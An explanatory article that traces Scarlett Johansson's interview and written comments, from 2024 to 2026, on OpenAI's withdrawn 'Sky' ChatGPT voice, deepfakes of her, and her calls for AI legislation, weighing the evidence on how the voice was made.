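# Scarlett Johansson's interview comments on the OpenAI "Sky" voice episode, 2024 to 2026

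## What was the Sky episode, and what did Johansson say at the time?

In May 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, withdrew Sky, one of the chatbot's five synthetic voices, after the American actor Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like her. She then disclosed that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried to hire her to voice ChatGPT and that she had refused. OpenAI denied imitating her and said the voice belonged to another actress, whom it did not name. In press interviews from July 2024 onwards, Johansson cited the episode to argue that people have very little protection when somebody misuses their face or voice with AI. Readers need to know what happened in September 2023 and May 2024 to follow those interviews.

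Johansson has acted in films since 1994, and those in which she plays a lead have earned more than $15 billion worldwide. The role relevant to the Sky episode is in *Her* (2013), which Spike Jonze wrote and directed, and in which audiences only hear her voice. She plays an artificially intelligent operating system that names itself Samantha. A lonely man named Theodore (Joaquin Phoenix) buys it and falls in love with it. Samantha later admits to talking with thousands of other people at the same time and loving hundreds of them, and then leaves. Jonze had shot the film with another actor, Samantha Morton, in the role, but decided during editing that the character needed something different and replaced her with Johansson.

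The film *Her* made Johansson's voice the obvious comparison for any warm, female-sounding conversational AI, which helps explain why she took offence. It also complicates her complaint, since talking with a charming machine might remind a listener of Samantha, the film's AI, as much as the sound of the voice does.

### From the offer to the withdrawal

Fortune (2024) reported that Altman had called the film his favourite science fiction movie at an event in September 2023, the month in which he approached Johansson. The two accounts of their dealings are Johansson's public statement and OpenAI's post *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024). OpenAI published the post on 19 May 2024 and added the dates of Altman's contacts three days later. The accounts agree on the main events but differ on some details.

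OpenAI says it cast the actor for Sky before it approached Johansson. Independent casting directors put out a call for actors on 10 May 2023 and received more than 400 submissions in under a week. They cut these to 14 and presented their favourites to OpenAI, which chose five voices: Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky. The five actors recorded in San Francisco in June and July. Altman spoke with Johansson and her team on 11 September about her becoming a sixth voice. She declined through her agent a week later. The five voices went live in ChatGPT on 25 September.

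Johansson described a slightly bigger offer. She recalled Altman wanting her "to voice the current ChatGPT 4.0 system", and she did not mention other voices. She said she refused for "personal reasons", which she explained more fully to the New York Times that July.

Sky had already been in the product for more than seven months before the dispute. Johansson's statement refers to "the newest system named 'Sky'", which suggests that the voice arrived with the May launch. The new release in May was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could hold a spoken conversation far more naturally than its predecessors, handling interruptions and changing its tone.

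Johansson says that Altman contacted her agent two days before the demonstration and asked her to reconsider. OpenAI dates the contact to 10 May, three days before, and says its purpose was to give notice of the coming launch and ask whether she might join later as an additional voice. The disagreement about purpose matters more than the one about the date, because inviting her to become a future voice differs from making a last attempt to get her consent to a voice that was about to be demonstrated. On either account, the launch came before the two sides had reached any understanding. Johansson wrote, "Before we could connect, the system was out there."

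The demonstration took place on 13 May 2024. Grantham-Philips (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *Scarlett Johansson says she's 'shocked, angered and in disbelief'*, that the chatbot talked in real time, put "more drama" into its voice on request and tried to read a person's mood from a video of their face. In clips that OpenAI released, a female voice complimented an employee on his OpenAI hoodie and, when praised, told the speaker to stop because he was making it blush. Many viewers found this flirtatious, and many thought of *Her*. Altman posted the single word "her" on X the same day.

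Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, meanwhile played down the comparison. She told NPR that the company had not modelled any voice on the film, and that the resemblance reflected "our imagination, our storytelling as a society" more than the technology. She added that she had had to go and listen to Johansson's voice. Michigan Public's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024) includes these remarks and is the text of the NPR report that first disclosed that Johansson's lawyers were involved. They had sent OpenAI two letters asking how it had made Sky. OpenAI says its conversations with her team began on 15 May.

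Just before midnight Pacific time on Sunday 19 May, OpenAI announced that it was pausing Sky, saying it had "heard questions" about how it chose the voices. Grantham-Philips (2024), in *OpenAI says chatbot voice is 'not an imitation of Scarlett Johansson'*, reported on Monday afternoon that the company would not comment further on why it was withdrawing a voice it had just defended. Johansson's statement came out that evening, after OpenAI had denied that the voice was an imitation of her.

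### The statement of 20 May

Johansson's statement runs to about 300 words, and Quartz printed it in full. She says Altman made her an offer, arguing that her voice would be "comforting to people" and that by lending it she could "bridge the gap between tech companies and creatives". She says she declined, and that he approached her again through her agent days before the launch. OpenAI has confirmed both approaches and the refusal. She also says she felt forced to hire lawyers, and that OpenAI "reluctantly agreed" to take Sky down after they sent two letters. Altman, however, said OpenAI withdrew the voice out of respect for her.

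She also writes that friends, family and the general public had remarked on the likeness, and that her closest friends and news outlets could not tell the voices apart. This is decent evidence that people noticed the resemblance, but it doesn't show how the resemblance came about, since two people can sound alike by chance.

Johansson said she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief that Mr. Altman would pursue a ..." so close to her own. The word "pursue" implies that he sought out such a voice, though she had no direct knowledge of what OpenAI had looked for. She offered one piece of evidence about intent, Altman's "her" post, and described it carefully, saying he had "even insinuated that the similarity was intentional". *Scarlett Johansson reacts to OpenAI using similar voice to hers* (Bernabe and Thompson, 2024), an ABC News article, reported that she had called Altman's use of the voice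 "intentional", but she had said only that he hinted the similarity was intentional.

Johansson's suspicion was reasonable given what she knew, but nothing she knew ruled out the innocent explanation. The post does show that Altman was happy for people to connect his product with the film. He may have been happy because OpenAI had set out to recreate Samantha, or because talking assistants had begun to resemble the one in his favourite movie. The second approach to her agent is just as ambiguous. Altman might have wanted her agreement before the launch because he knew that Sky sounded like her, or he might simply have wanted her voice. If he thought he already had a passable copy, he had less need of the original.

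Johansson says in the statement that her lawyers had asked OpenAI for "the exact process" behind the voice. She ends by saying she looks forward to "transparency and the passage of appropriate legislation" to protect individual rights. She names no bill and does not ask for money. The published copies differ in one word. In Quartz's copy, the lawyers ask how OpenAI "recreated" the Sky voice, which would suggest that it copied an existing one. The text that Bernabe and Thompson received from her publicist has "created", as other copies do, so no conclusion should rest on "recreated".

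Johansson never says that OpenAI used recordings of her. Axios' *Scarlett Johansson says lawyers got OpenAI to shut down "Her" voice* called this a key open question at the time.

### Likeness, deepfakes, replicas and soundalikes

Johansson presented her complaint as part of a struggle everyone faces with deepfakes and "the protection of our own likeness". A deepfake is a synthetic video, image or recording that makes a real person appear to do or say something they did not. A person's likeness is whatever others recognise them by, including their face, body and voice.

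American bills and laws tend to use the term "digital replica" instead of "deepfake". The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024), published two months after the Sky dispute, defines a digital replica as a video, image or audio recording "digitally created or manipulated to realistically but falsely depict an individual". The Office treats the two terms as interchangeable, but it acknowledges that "deepfake" often suggests deceit or missing consent. A digital replica can be welcome to the person it depicts. After a stroke severely limited his speech, the country singer Randy Travis used AI to release his first new song in over a decade. But Drake and The Weeknd knew nothing of "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song with AI-made versions of their voices, until it was out and drawing millions of listeners.

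A soundalike is a human performer whose voice resembles a known person's, either naturally or through imitation. The standard legal example is the singer Bette Midler's case against the Ford Motor Company. *Scarlett Johansson's Fight Against OpenAI* (2024), an article in the law school journal Fordham IPLJ, compares that case with the Sky dispute. Midler turned down a car commercial, and another singer then recorded it in her style. The court held that a seller violates California law by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Midler relied on her right of publicity, which comes mostly from state law and lets people control the commercial use of their identity. In Georgetown University's interview *OpenAI v. Scarlett Johansson*, law professor Kristelia García said the main legal issue over Sky was likewise whether using a voice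 that "sounds like" Johansson's violates that right.

The two sides were disputing how OpenAI made Sky. If OpenAI had built the voice from Johansson's films and interviews, Sky would be a digital replica of her, made without her consent. If it had hired an actress and asked her to sound like Johansson, or like Samantha, the case would look much more like Midler's. If it had hired an actress who happened to sound that way, Sky would be a replica of that actress, made with her agreement, and the likeness to Johansson would be coincidental. Johansson's word "pursue" fits the second case best, but her statement does not commit her to it. She could hardly have known which case applied without the account of the process that her lawyers were asking for.

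### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI wrote that AI voices should not deliberately mimic a celebrity's and that Sky's voice "belongs to a different professional actress using her own natural speaking voice". It withheld the actress's name to protect her privacy. After Johansson's statement, Altman issued his own, saying that the voice "was never intended to resemble hers" and that OpenAI had cast the actress before any outreach to Johansson. He apologised for how OpenAI had communicated with Johansson, but not for the voice itself: "We are sorry to Ms. Johansson that we didn't communicate better."

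The dates are the strongest part of this reply. If the actress recorded in June and July 2023, OpenAI cannot have hired her as a substitute after Johansson declined in September. Washington Post reporters examined casting records that support the company on this point, in The Spokesman-Review's *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show*.

But the dates rebut only a narrower charge than the one Johansson made, because OpenAI could have looked for a voice like Samantha's before contacting the actor who played her. The 2023 casting is also not the whole history of what people heard in May 2024. OpenAI mentions that the actors had since done additional work for GPT-4o's new voice capabilities, but it does not date that work or describe the directions it gave. Altman's statement does not mention the "her" post, the only evidence of intent that Johansson had cited.

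OpenAI's post provides a fair amount of the account Johansson's lawyers wanted. It includes the criteria for the voices (approachable, warm, charismatic, "timeless"), the numbers, and the order of events. It contains almost nothing about the engineering beyond the remark that the voices "are sampled from" the actors.

Johansson did not sue, so she has never alleged in court that OpenAI used her recordings, and OpenAI has never had to explain under oath how it made Sky. The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*, written while her lawyers were still in contact with OpenAI, noted that she had not filed a lawsuit. Later in 2024, the ABA Journal, the magazine of the American Bar Association, still discussed a lawsuit as hypothetical and mentioned that a congressional subcommittee had invited her to testify. That November, Fordham IPLJ said a ruling was unlikely any time soon because OpenAI had already pulled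 the voice. All-In Predictions (2025), a website that checks forecasts against later events, found no report of a lawsuit or settlement up to late November 2025. None had come to public notice by early December 2026, though a private settlement remains possible.

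## What did she tell the New York Times in July 2024?

Johansson first discussed the dispute at length in an interview with New York Times columnist Maureen Dowd, published on Saturday 13 July 2024. Tan's Business Insider article, *Scarlett Johansson says Sam Altman could be a decent Marvel villain*, gives the day as Saturday, and Fortune had quoted the interview by the following Monday. Johansson was promoting *Fly Me to the Moon*, a romantic comedy about a faked moon landing and the first film from her own production company. It had premiered in New York on 8 July.

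OpenAI was one of several subjects in the interview. *A study in Scarlett* (Dowd, 2024), a partial reprint in an Australian magazine that September, also covers politics, antisemitism, walking around New York and an old lawsuit against Disney. Johansson's remarks about AI take up a few short passages. She had worded her May statement carefully and issued it in writing, with lawyers already involved. Her July remarks were looser, so individual phrases in them deserve less weight.

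In her own summary of the dispute, Dowd writes that Altman had asked Johansson to be the voice of Sky, but neither side says that. Johansson said he asked her to voice the ChatGPT system, and OpenAI described a sixth voice alongside Sky and the other four. The mistake matters because an offer to play Sky would make the actress who did play it look like Johansson's replacement. According to Dowd, Altman also explained that this actress "just happened to have a similar voice". In his published statement, he did not concede any similarity and said only that OpenAI never intended the voice to resemble Johansson's.

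### Anger

Johansson told Dowd that it was "surreal" when the voice went "out into the wild" and messages about it suddenly began to arrive. A friend texted her husband, the comedian Colin Jost, "Have you heard the new ChatGPT voice, it sounds exactly like your wife." On 18 May, two days before Johansson first commented publicly, Jost also had to read out a joke on *Saturday Night Live* that a colleague had written to embarrass him. It described the new voice feature as "inspired by" her character in *Her*.

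"I had actively avoided being a part of the conversation," she said, which was why she found it so disturbing. She remembered thinking, "How did I get wrapped up in this?" and added, "It was crazy. I was so angry." Some outlets printed "the [AI] conversation", which is very probably what she meant, although she had spoken publicly about deepfakes in 2018.

Johansson's complaint had shifted a little since May. In her May statement she was angry that Altman would "pursue" a voice so like hers, and whether that anger was justified depends on what OpenAI was looking for when it cast Sky. By July she was angry at being drawn into an argument she had tried to stay out of. She would have been drawn in even if the resemblance were chance, since the messages and jokes would have come anyway. That makes the July complaint easier to accept, but also less of a charge against OpenAI, because nobody is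 to blame for a coincidence. Altman is still responsible for his "her" post, which invited the public to think of an actor who had already turned him down.

### Why she refused the offer

In May, Johansson had said only that she declined the job for "personal reasons." In July, she gave Dowd a fuller explanation. She recalled telling Altman, "No, thank you. Not for me," and said, "I felt I did not want to be at the forefront of that." She said taking the job "went against my core values" and added, "I also felt for my children it would be strange."

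In her remark about the forefront, Johansson seems to be replying to Altman's pitch. By her account, he had told her that she could bridge the gap between technology companies and creative people, which would have made her a public face for AI as well as a voice. In the Fortune article *Black Widow Scarlett Johansson bites back*, Berger (2024) describes AI as a focal point of the 2023 Hollywood writers' and actors' strikes. The actors were still on strike when Altman made his offer that September, which would have made the role uncomfortable. Johansson doesn't mention the strike in any of her quoted remarks, so it may have played no part in her decision, though she would have been aware of it.

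Johansson regarded her refusal as a matter of principle, but she doesn't say which "core values" she meant. She may have been thinking of other performers' livelihoods, disliked the idea of a machine that imitates intimacy, or distrusted a technology that, according to Fox News, she called "nebulous". These reasons would lead to different views of Sky. Someone who thinks AI voices threaten actors' work has reason to object to Sky even if a consenting actress recorded it and was properly paid, while someone who merely doesn't want to lend her own voice to a chatbot has no reason to object to another actress doing so.

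Her children seem to have been another reason. NTD's *'Went Against My Core Values'* (2024) reported that their likely reaction played a major role in her decision, but she introduced the point with "also" and did not rank it among her reasons. She also did not explain what she thought would be strange. Presumably she meant that they would grow up with a machine that spoke to them and to millions of strangers in their mother's voice.

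She also said she had told nobody about the offer except her husband. "I don't like to kiss and tell," she said. This can't be literally true, since she declined through her agent and OpenAI says her team took part in the first conversation. She must mean she told nobody who didn't need to know.

If she told no friends about the offer, the friends who noticed a resemblance in May did so without knowing that Altman had tried to hire her. That makes their reactions slightly better evidence that the voices were alike, though they may still have had the film in mind. Her silence also counts against any suspicion that she wanted publicity from the refusal, since she kept the story private for eight months and told it only after OpenAI had publicly denied imitating her.

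Johansson gave this explanation ten months after she refused, and the public quarrel in between could easily have made her refusal look more principled in hindsight than it felt at the time. Still, the explanation is consistent with her statement in May that she declined for personal reasons, since those could include both her conscience and worry about her children.

### The "dark wormhole"

Her other comments on AI were about deepfakes, which she likened to a "dark wormhole" that nobody ever gets out of. She said that when you get something taken down in one place, it "pops up somewhere else", and that other countries have different laws and rules. For example, she said that if a former partner puts out deepfake pornography as revenge, "your whole life can be completely ruined".

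Johansson's wormhole is a fair image for a practical problem. If a site removes a video on request, anyone who saved a copy can upload it to another site, and the victim has to begin again. The second site may operate from a country whose laws give her no way to force a removal. Even when every known copy is gone, she can't be sure that nobody has saved another.

The "your" in her example is hypothetical, and she wasn't describing her own experience. The example also extends her argument beyond film stars, since the victim could be anyone with a former partner and the culprit is a private person acting out of spite, with no product to sell. It is reasonable to paraphrase her as saying that everyone is exposed or vulnerable, though neither word appears in her quoted remarks.

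Outlets disagreed about what Johansson meant by the wormhole. Berger introduces the line by saying that the Sky incident had left Johansson with a bad taste in her mouth, so a reader could think that the thing that keeps coming back is the voice. The Independent's *Scarlett Johansson thinks OpenAI CEO Sam Altman would 'make a good Marvel villain'* says she was talking about digital replicas and deepfakes. So does the trade publication Deadline, whose report the gossip site Celebitchy reprinted in *Scarlett Johansson on her legal battle against Disney*. The Independent and Deadline must be right, because the description doesn't fit Sky, which ran on one company's computers. Her lawyers knew where to send their letters, and OpenAI could switch the voice off for everyone at once, which it did within a week of the demonstration.

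If OpenAI's account is right, Sky was not a deepfake, because the voice came from an actress who had agreed to the work and the company never told users they were hearing Johansson. Even if OpenAI had hired a soundalike on purpose, her complaint would be more like Bette Midler's than that of a woman whose former partner faked a pornographic video of her.

Sky is a poor example of the danger she described. Sky and deepfakes do share the experience of losing control over something that identifies you and having to find out afterwards what you can do about it, which probably explains how she got from one to the other in conversation. But whether OpenAI set out to imitate her makes little difference to her warning about revenge pornography, so the evidence for that warning has to come from deepfakes.

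An American law of the kind she called for in May could bind OpenAI and other companies that operate in the United States. But it would do much less about a foreign site that ignores American courts, which is one of the two problems she raised with Dowd. She didn't propose a solution to that problem in the remarks that outlets quoted.

Johansson also worried about the pace of change. "I think technologies move faster than our fragile human egos can process it," she said, and she thought the effects were visible everywhere, especially among young people. "This technology is coming like a thousand-foot wave." Her wormhole comment was about remedies, and better laws or quicker removals might help there, but this worry is about how people cope with rapid change and would apply even to technologies that copy nobody's face or voice. She named no particular effect on young people, so there is little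 to test. Still, the remark suggests that her unease about AI went beyond the use of her own likeness, which fits with her having turned down the job before any dispute arose.

### The villain joke and the headlines

Dowd jokingly asked whether Altman would make a good Marvel villain. Johansson, who had played the Marvel hero Black Widow for about a decade, replied, "I guess he would — maybe with a robotic arm."

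Early coverage led with the quip. Fortune's headline described her as biting back at Altman. In the Euronews article *Scarlett Johansson hits out at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Mouriquand called the quip part of an "ongoing feud". Most of these articles mentioned in the text that Dowd had raised the idea, but a reader who saw only the Fortune or Business Insider headline would have thought Johansson had volunteered it.

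The articles that led with the joke mostly left out why she had refused the offer. Berger, Tan and The Independent don't quote her remarks about core values or children. Tan also omits her remarks about the wormhole and the former partner, keeping only the one about the wave. Mouriquand reports all of these remarks. About a week after publication, Fox News, NTD and others ran articles that led with the refusal and dropped the joke. NTD ended the deepfake quotation just before she mentioned the former partner, leaving out the only example that didn't involve celebrities or companies.

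The emphasis on Altman made her argument come across as a dispute between a film star and a chief executive, which encouraged readers to take sides between two rich and famous people. Her most serious claim did not involve Altman and was about people without money or fame.

Some retellings also made her accusation stronger than it was. Mouriquand writes that her May statement said OpenAI "mimicked" her voice, but she had written only that Altman would "pursue" a similar one. Berger says the dispute was over the alleged use of her image without consent, although Sky was only a voice.

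### The Disney comparison

Johansson sounded more forgiving about Disney. She had sued the studio in 2021 for releasing *Black Widow* on its streaming service the same day as in cinemas. Her pay depended heavily on cinema ticket sales, and she said the simultaneous release broke her contract. Disney accused her of "callous disregard" for the effects of the pandemic and disclosed that she had received $20 million. The studio settled within three months.

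She told Dowd "I don't hold a grudge", a remark JoBlo used for its headline, *Scarlett Johansson says she doesn't hold a grudge against Disney*. She blamed the dispute with Disney on "poor judgment and poor leadership at that time". She said she had been "incredibly disappointed" and had held out hope until her team told her that she had to act.

Several outlets contrasted her calm about Disney with her anger at OpenAI. Deadline may be right that her feelings about Altman had not softened much, but she spoke of the anger in the past tense, and she isn't quoted on how she felt about him by July. She might have been calmer about Disney because three years had passed, the studio had settled, and the chief executive responsible had left. The Sky dispute was two months old and had ended without an admission or a known settlement. Celebitchy speculated that she might also want to work with Disney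 again.

Dowd pairs the two disputes and calls Johansson's record against very large companies "two for two". Both companies gave way, but only Disney had signed a contract with her that she could ask a court to enforce. She had turned down OpenAI's job, so to win in court she would have had to show that a voice OpenAI said belonged to another woman violated her rights in her own voice.

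## How did her view develop from 2018 to 2026?

Johansson had used the wormhole image years before she spoke to Dowd. At the end of 2018, she told the Washington Post that the internet was "a vast wormhole of darkness that eats itself". She was talking about fake pornography, and she thought there was little anyone could do about it. By February 2025, she was urging the US government to pass laws. Her view changed, but less than those two remarks suggest. She still had doubts about remedies after Sky, and she had worried about other people from the start.

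### Fake pornography in 2018

The Post's feature was about people using AI to put women's faces into pornographic videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), which carried it that January, reported that fakers had put Johansson into dozens of graphic sex scenes in the previous year. One video, falsely described as leaked footage, had drawn more than 1.5 million views on a major porn site.

She said that nothing could stop someone from pasting "my image or anyone else's" onto another body and making the result as realistic as they liked. She feared it might already be too late for women and children to protect themselves. She described trying to protect yourself from the internet and its depravity as "basically a lost cause", with fake videos as one example. TheWrap, an entertainment news site, reported this more narrowly, writing that she said the fight against deepfake pornography had become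 a "lost cause".

These remarks suggest that she was worried about other people before the Sky episode, since she included "anyone else's" image in her warning more than five years before OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o. The episode gave her a new grievance, this time against an identifiable company. The people who made the pornographic videos were mostly anonymous, which may be one reason she sounded so resigned about them.

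### The Kanye West video

In February 2025, a deepfake video spread on social media that appeared to show Johansson and other Jewish celebrities, including Adam Sandler, Jerry Seinfeld, Steven Spielberg and Mark Zuckerberg, responding to the rapper Kanye West. West had been making antisemitic remarks and selling a swastika shirt on his website, until the e-commerce company Shopify took it down. In the CNN report *Scarlett Johansson calls for AI laws after fake video of celebrities*, Wagmeister described Johansson's image wearing a T-shirt with a raised middle finger, a Jewish star and West's name.

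The British fact-checkers Full Fact reported in *Viral video of celebrities wearing t-shirts protesting against Kanye West* that none of the celebrities in the video had taken part. In *AI-generated video of celebrities in anti-Kanye shirts spreads online*, O'Rourke, writing for the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, rated as false the claim that the footage was real. She quoted a newspaper that credited "an Israeli team of generative AI entrepreneurs" and called the work expert.

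Johansson responded with a written statement to People magazine, which TheWrap's *Scarlett Johansson Slams AI-Created Video of Celebrities Denouncing Kanye West* quotes at length. Friends had told her about Sky, and she wrote that family and friends had also told her about the video. She said she had no tolerance for antisemitism, but she objected to the video even though she agreed with its message. People had to speak out against the misuse of AI "no matter its messaging", she wrote, or they risked "losing a hold on reality".

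Johansson agreed with the video's message, and complaining about it risked looking like a defence of West. That she complained anyway is fairly good evidence that she objects to the use of her image without consent, whatever message it is used to convey.

She also wrote that "the potential for hate speech multiplied by AI" was a far greater threat than any one person who owns up to it. This reason is harder to follow, because the video attacked hate speech. She presumably meant that the same tools could just as easily have shown her praising West, and that people who share a fake because they like its message will find it harder to object to the next one.

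The video illustrates her warning much better than Sky does. It was plainly a deepfake that used her face without her permission, and no other actress's natural appearance could explain the resemblance. Johansson didn't separate the two cases, and her description of herself as "a very public victim of AI" presumably covers both.

She then called it "terrifying" that Washington was "paralyzed" over AI when "several progressive countries", which she didn't name, had responded responsibly. She wrote that there was "a 1000-foot wave coming", reusing an image that Berger had quoted from the New York Times interview. In July 2024 she had used it to describe change that people could not keep up with, but now she used it to argue for legislation.

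In May 2024 she ended a complaint about her own voice by asking for "appropriate legislation" to protect individual rights. In February 2025 she made a broader request, that "legislation limiting AI use" be a top priority, and spent most of the second half of her statement on it. A law against unauthorised digital replicas would meet the first request but would not limit most uses of AI. She may not have intended the difference, since the rest of the statement concerns fakes and hate speech.

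### Boundaries

Her next published remarks came in an InStyle cover story in March 2025. She asked how people were going to protect themselves if "that can happen to me", and said, "There's no boundary here; we're setting ourselves up to be taken advantage of." Mattingly's *Marvel Actress Calls for AI 'Boundaries' as Use of Tech Grows* takes "that" to mean the Sky episode. This is probably right, since magazines often conduct cover interviews weeks before publication and Johansson may not have seen the West video yet. She began the answer with "Particularly with the A.I. piece", so she seems to have been discussing more than one fight, perhaps including the one with Disney.

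The argument is that if a film star with lawyers and a publicist can't prevent this, nobody can. It holds up reasonably well for prevention, because neither her fame nor her refusal kept a voice that people took for hers out of ChatGPT. It holds up less well for removal, because OpenAI withdrew Sky within about a week, and an unknown person who sent the same two letters might have waited much longer for an answer. Her case therefore understates how hard it would be for other people to get something taken down. However, her fame also made the resemblance newsworthy, and few people have a voice that millions would recognise in a chatbot.

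Johansson's phrase "setting ourselves up" in InStyle is a small change from 2018, when she said that nothing could stop the fakers. It describes people as leaving themselves open, which implies that they could do otherwise.

She didn't volunteer to lead them. "I don't need to be beating the drum the whole time," she said. "That's not my place." She also said that she was not afraid of "being invalidated", and that having built a career, she could stand up for herself without feeling that she "would disappear". Mattingly connects this with a fear that AI will destroy that career, but the quoted words are more about her confidence that she was established enough to complain about a powerful company and still find work.

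In the same interview she explained why she had turned down Universal's request to join Instagram in time for the release of *Jurassic World Rebirth*. CFJC Today's *Scarlett Johansson Declined Request To Join Instagram For 'Jurassic World' Release* (2025) quotes her as saying that her work was "all based in truth" and that she didn't enjoy social media. She didn't present this as a precaution against AI, and staying off Instagram would offer little protection, because anyone who wants to copy her face or voice can use three decades of her films.

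By May she was asking for the boundary she had found missing, telling Vanity Fair that AI would do harm without "some agreed-upon set of boundaries". In the next sentence, which Fox News also quotes, she wished that more people in the public eye would "support and speak out about that" and said she didn't know why they weren't. She didn't say who should agree on the boundaries. Congress could set them, but so could studios and actors through a contract, or AI companies on their own. This is vaguer than her February statement, which asked for legislation.

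The interview also contains her most widely misunderstood remark. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ quoted her as saying that "big tech guys" fund the film industry and the Oscars and that "we're being muzzled in all these different ways", then turned to Sky and her call for boundaries. A reader could easily conclude that technology companies were stopping actors from criticising AI.

The longer extract on the blog LaineyGossip shows that the interviewer had actually asked why Hollywood, once loud in its opposition to Donald Trump, now barely mentioned him at public events. Johansson reminded him who had attended the inauguration and said those people were funding the studios. When he asked how to fight that, she answered, "I don't know how you fight that." RTÉ combined the two answers into one quotation.

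Her example, the film *The Apprentice*, was also about Trump. Most studios turned it down. A small distributor picked it up and it received two Oscar nominations, but in her view the release was "buried".

The muzzling might still help explain the silence on AI. An actor whose next film depends on a technology company's money has at least as much reason to keep quiet about that company's products as about the president. But Johansson doesn't make this connection in her quoted remarks, and she said she didn't know why others weren't speaking up. She also began the muzzling remark with "I guess". One film's poor release is weak evidence of pressure over AI, and she herself criticised technology companies in a national magazine a few weeks before a major studio released her film. A simpler explanation, based on her InStyle answer, is that many performers would be afraid of disappearing if they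 complained.

The Independent reported that she felt alone in her fight. That goes further than her words, since she wished for "more people" but did not say there were none. AI had already been a central issue in the 2023 actors' strike, and many famous people have spoken about it since. Bryant (2026), in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*, reported on 30 November 2026 that more than 6,000 people had signed an open letter to the British government calling for a tougher response to AI deepfakes. Johansson's complaint in 2025 had been about the American government.

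Vanity Fair saw her as more of a campaigner than she saw herself. Its *Editor's Letter* for the issue credits her with "speaking out on behalf of artists seeking protection from AI overreach". But the risks she had described since 2018 were mostly to women, children and the public at large. She hardly mentions artists' livelihoods in the remarks that outlets quoted.

### Performance and trust

She came closer to that subject in the Sunday Times in late June 2025, when she said that AI could not replicate the "soulfulness" of a performance. According to Geo News' *Scarlett Johansson highlights 'haunting' dangers of AI to human society* (2025), she also accepted that AI could be useful in editing films, but saw a danger when it blurred the line between real and fake.

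This seems to conflict with her earlier complaints. In 2018 she said that fakers could make a video as realistic as they wanted, and in May 2024 she said that her closest friends couldn't tell Sky from her. If a machine can do that, it isn't obvious why it couldn't also give a performance. She could reply that fooling someone with a short clip is much easier than moving an audience for two hours. That is true, but it describes only today's tools, which keep improving. "Soulfulness" might instead mean something that only a person can put into a performance, however good the imitation sounds. In that case better tools wouldn't refute her, but audiences might not notice what was missing, and studios deciding whether to hire an actor would care about the audience's reaction.

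Her larger worry was that blurring real and fake threatens the trust that people need in each other "to continue as a society". She had already written in February of "losing a hold on reality", and the "fragile egos" she mentioned to the Sunday Times recall the "fragile human egos" of July 2024, but she had not combined these ideas before. In 2018 the victim of a fake was the person in it, but here the victims include everyone who watches, because people who know that any recording might be false have less reason to believe the true ones.

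This concern applies even when the person depicted has agreed. An actor could license a digital replica of herself, and viewers could still mistake it for her. To address that, someone would have to tell viewers what they were watching, which is separate from giving the actor control over her image.

Johansson discussed AI again in an interview with *CBS Sunday Morning* in April 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported her comments in that interview on the narrow roles open to young actresses in the early 2000s. CBS News' *Extended interview* page lists "the impact of artificial intelligence" among the subjects but does not include her views on it. Her remarks in The Sunday Times are therefore the latest firm evidence of her opinion.

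### From resignation to rules

Throughout this period, Johansson believed that people cannot protect themselves online by their own efforts. In 2018 she came close to giving up, but from May 2024 she asked legislators for help, and later she also asked for "agreed-upon" limits.

She has never explained why she thinks rules would work where self-protection fails. If the internet is a "virtually lawless" abyss, as she told the Post, then another law may not change much, and in July 2024 she was still pointing out that other countries have different laws. The Sky episode may have made her more hopeful, since the company gave way after lawyers wrote to it. By 2025 she also believed that some other countries were handling AI responsibly. But neither lawyers' letters nor other countries' policies help much against an anonymous person with a grudge.

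The shift also looks sharper than it was because some of her comments come from written statements and others from interviews. She called for legislation most clearly in the two written statements, of May 2024 and February 2025. In interviews she has usually been gloomier. Two months after the first statement she described a wormhole that nobody gets out of, and a month after the second she asked how people were going to protect themselves. The Vanity Fair remark about boundaries is the main exception. People tend to write statements with a demand in mind, often with advisers' help, while an interviewer is more likely to ask how they feel. So she may have both wanted laws and doubted them throughout, and expressed one view or the other depending on the occasion.

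Who she blamed changed more clearly. In 2018 she blamed the internet in general and whoever was doing the cutting and pasting. In May 2024 she blamed Altman and his company, and by February 2025 she blamed a government that had failed to act. This fits the move towards rules, because a government, unlike the internet in general, can pass a law.

She also began to use her own case differently. When she spoke to the Post, she referred to her image "or anyone else's", as though she were one target among many. After Sky, she argued that if it could happen to her, it could happen to other people. This made the warning more vivid, but it also based a general claim on a disputed example. The pornographic videos of 2018 would have supported the claim better, since nobody disputes that they were fake and made without her consent.

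Her reluctance to campaign has hardly changed. She told Dowd that she had actively avoided the conversation about AI, and told InStyle that leading it was not her place. This is in some tension with her wish that more public figures would speak, though she could fairly say that if others spoke too, one person would not have to do it all the time. Most of her remarks since Sky come from interviews she gave around film releases, and the CBS conversation also covered her skincare company. She issued the two written statements within about a week of the public release of something that looked or sounded like her.

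## Does the evidence support her view that anyone is vulnerable?

In InStyle, Johansson asked how other people could protect themselves if this could happen to her. Her question contains an argument in three steps: a company used a voice like hers after she had refused to supply one; she is famous and can pay lawyers; and most people have neither advantage, so they are even less protected. The conclusion might be true even if Sky is a poor example of the problem, so each step is worth testing separately.

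### Whose voice was it?

"Used a voice like hers" could mean that OpenAI built Sky from her recordings, that it set out to imitate her, or that listeners mistook Sky for her. People treated these claims as one in May 2024, but the evidence on each differs.

The fullest account of the casting is the Washington Post investigation that The Spokesman-Review reprinted. In its casting flier, OpenAI asked for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging (and) charismatic" voices. The reporters found no request for anyone who sounded like Johansson. They interviewed people involved in the casting and the agent of the actress who voiced Sky. According to the agent, the actress said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her*. The reporters also listened to short recordings of the actress's first voice test, and her natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

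OpenAI is very unlikely to have cloned Johansson's voice. The voice test is the best evidence about the recordings. If the actress already sounded like Sky when she auditioned, OpenAI did not need Johansson's films to create the voice. OpenAI did supply the documents, and the actress's agent has an interest in defending her, but faking the evidence would have required a false audition tape and help from the agent and the casting directors. IT Brew (2024) reported that a synthetic media expert had also found no match between Sky and Johansson's real voice.

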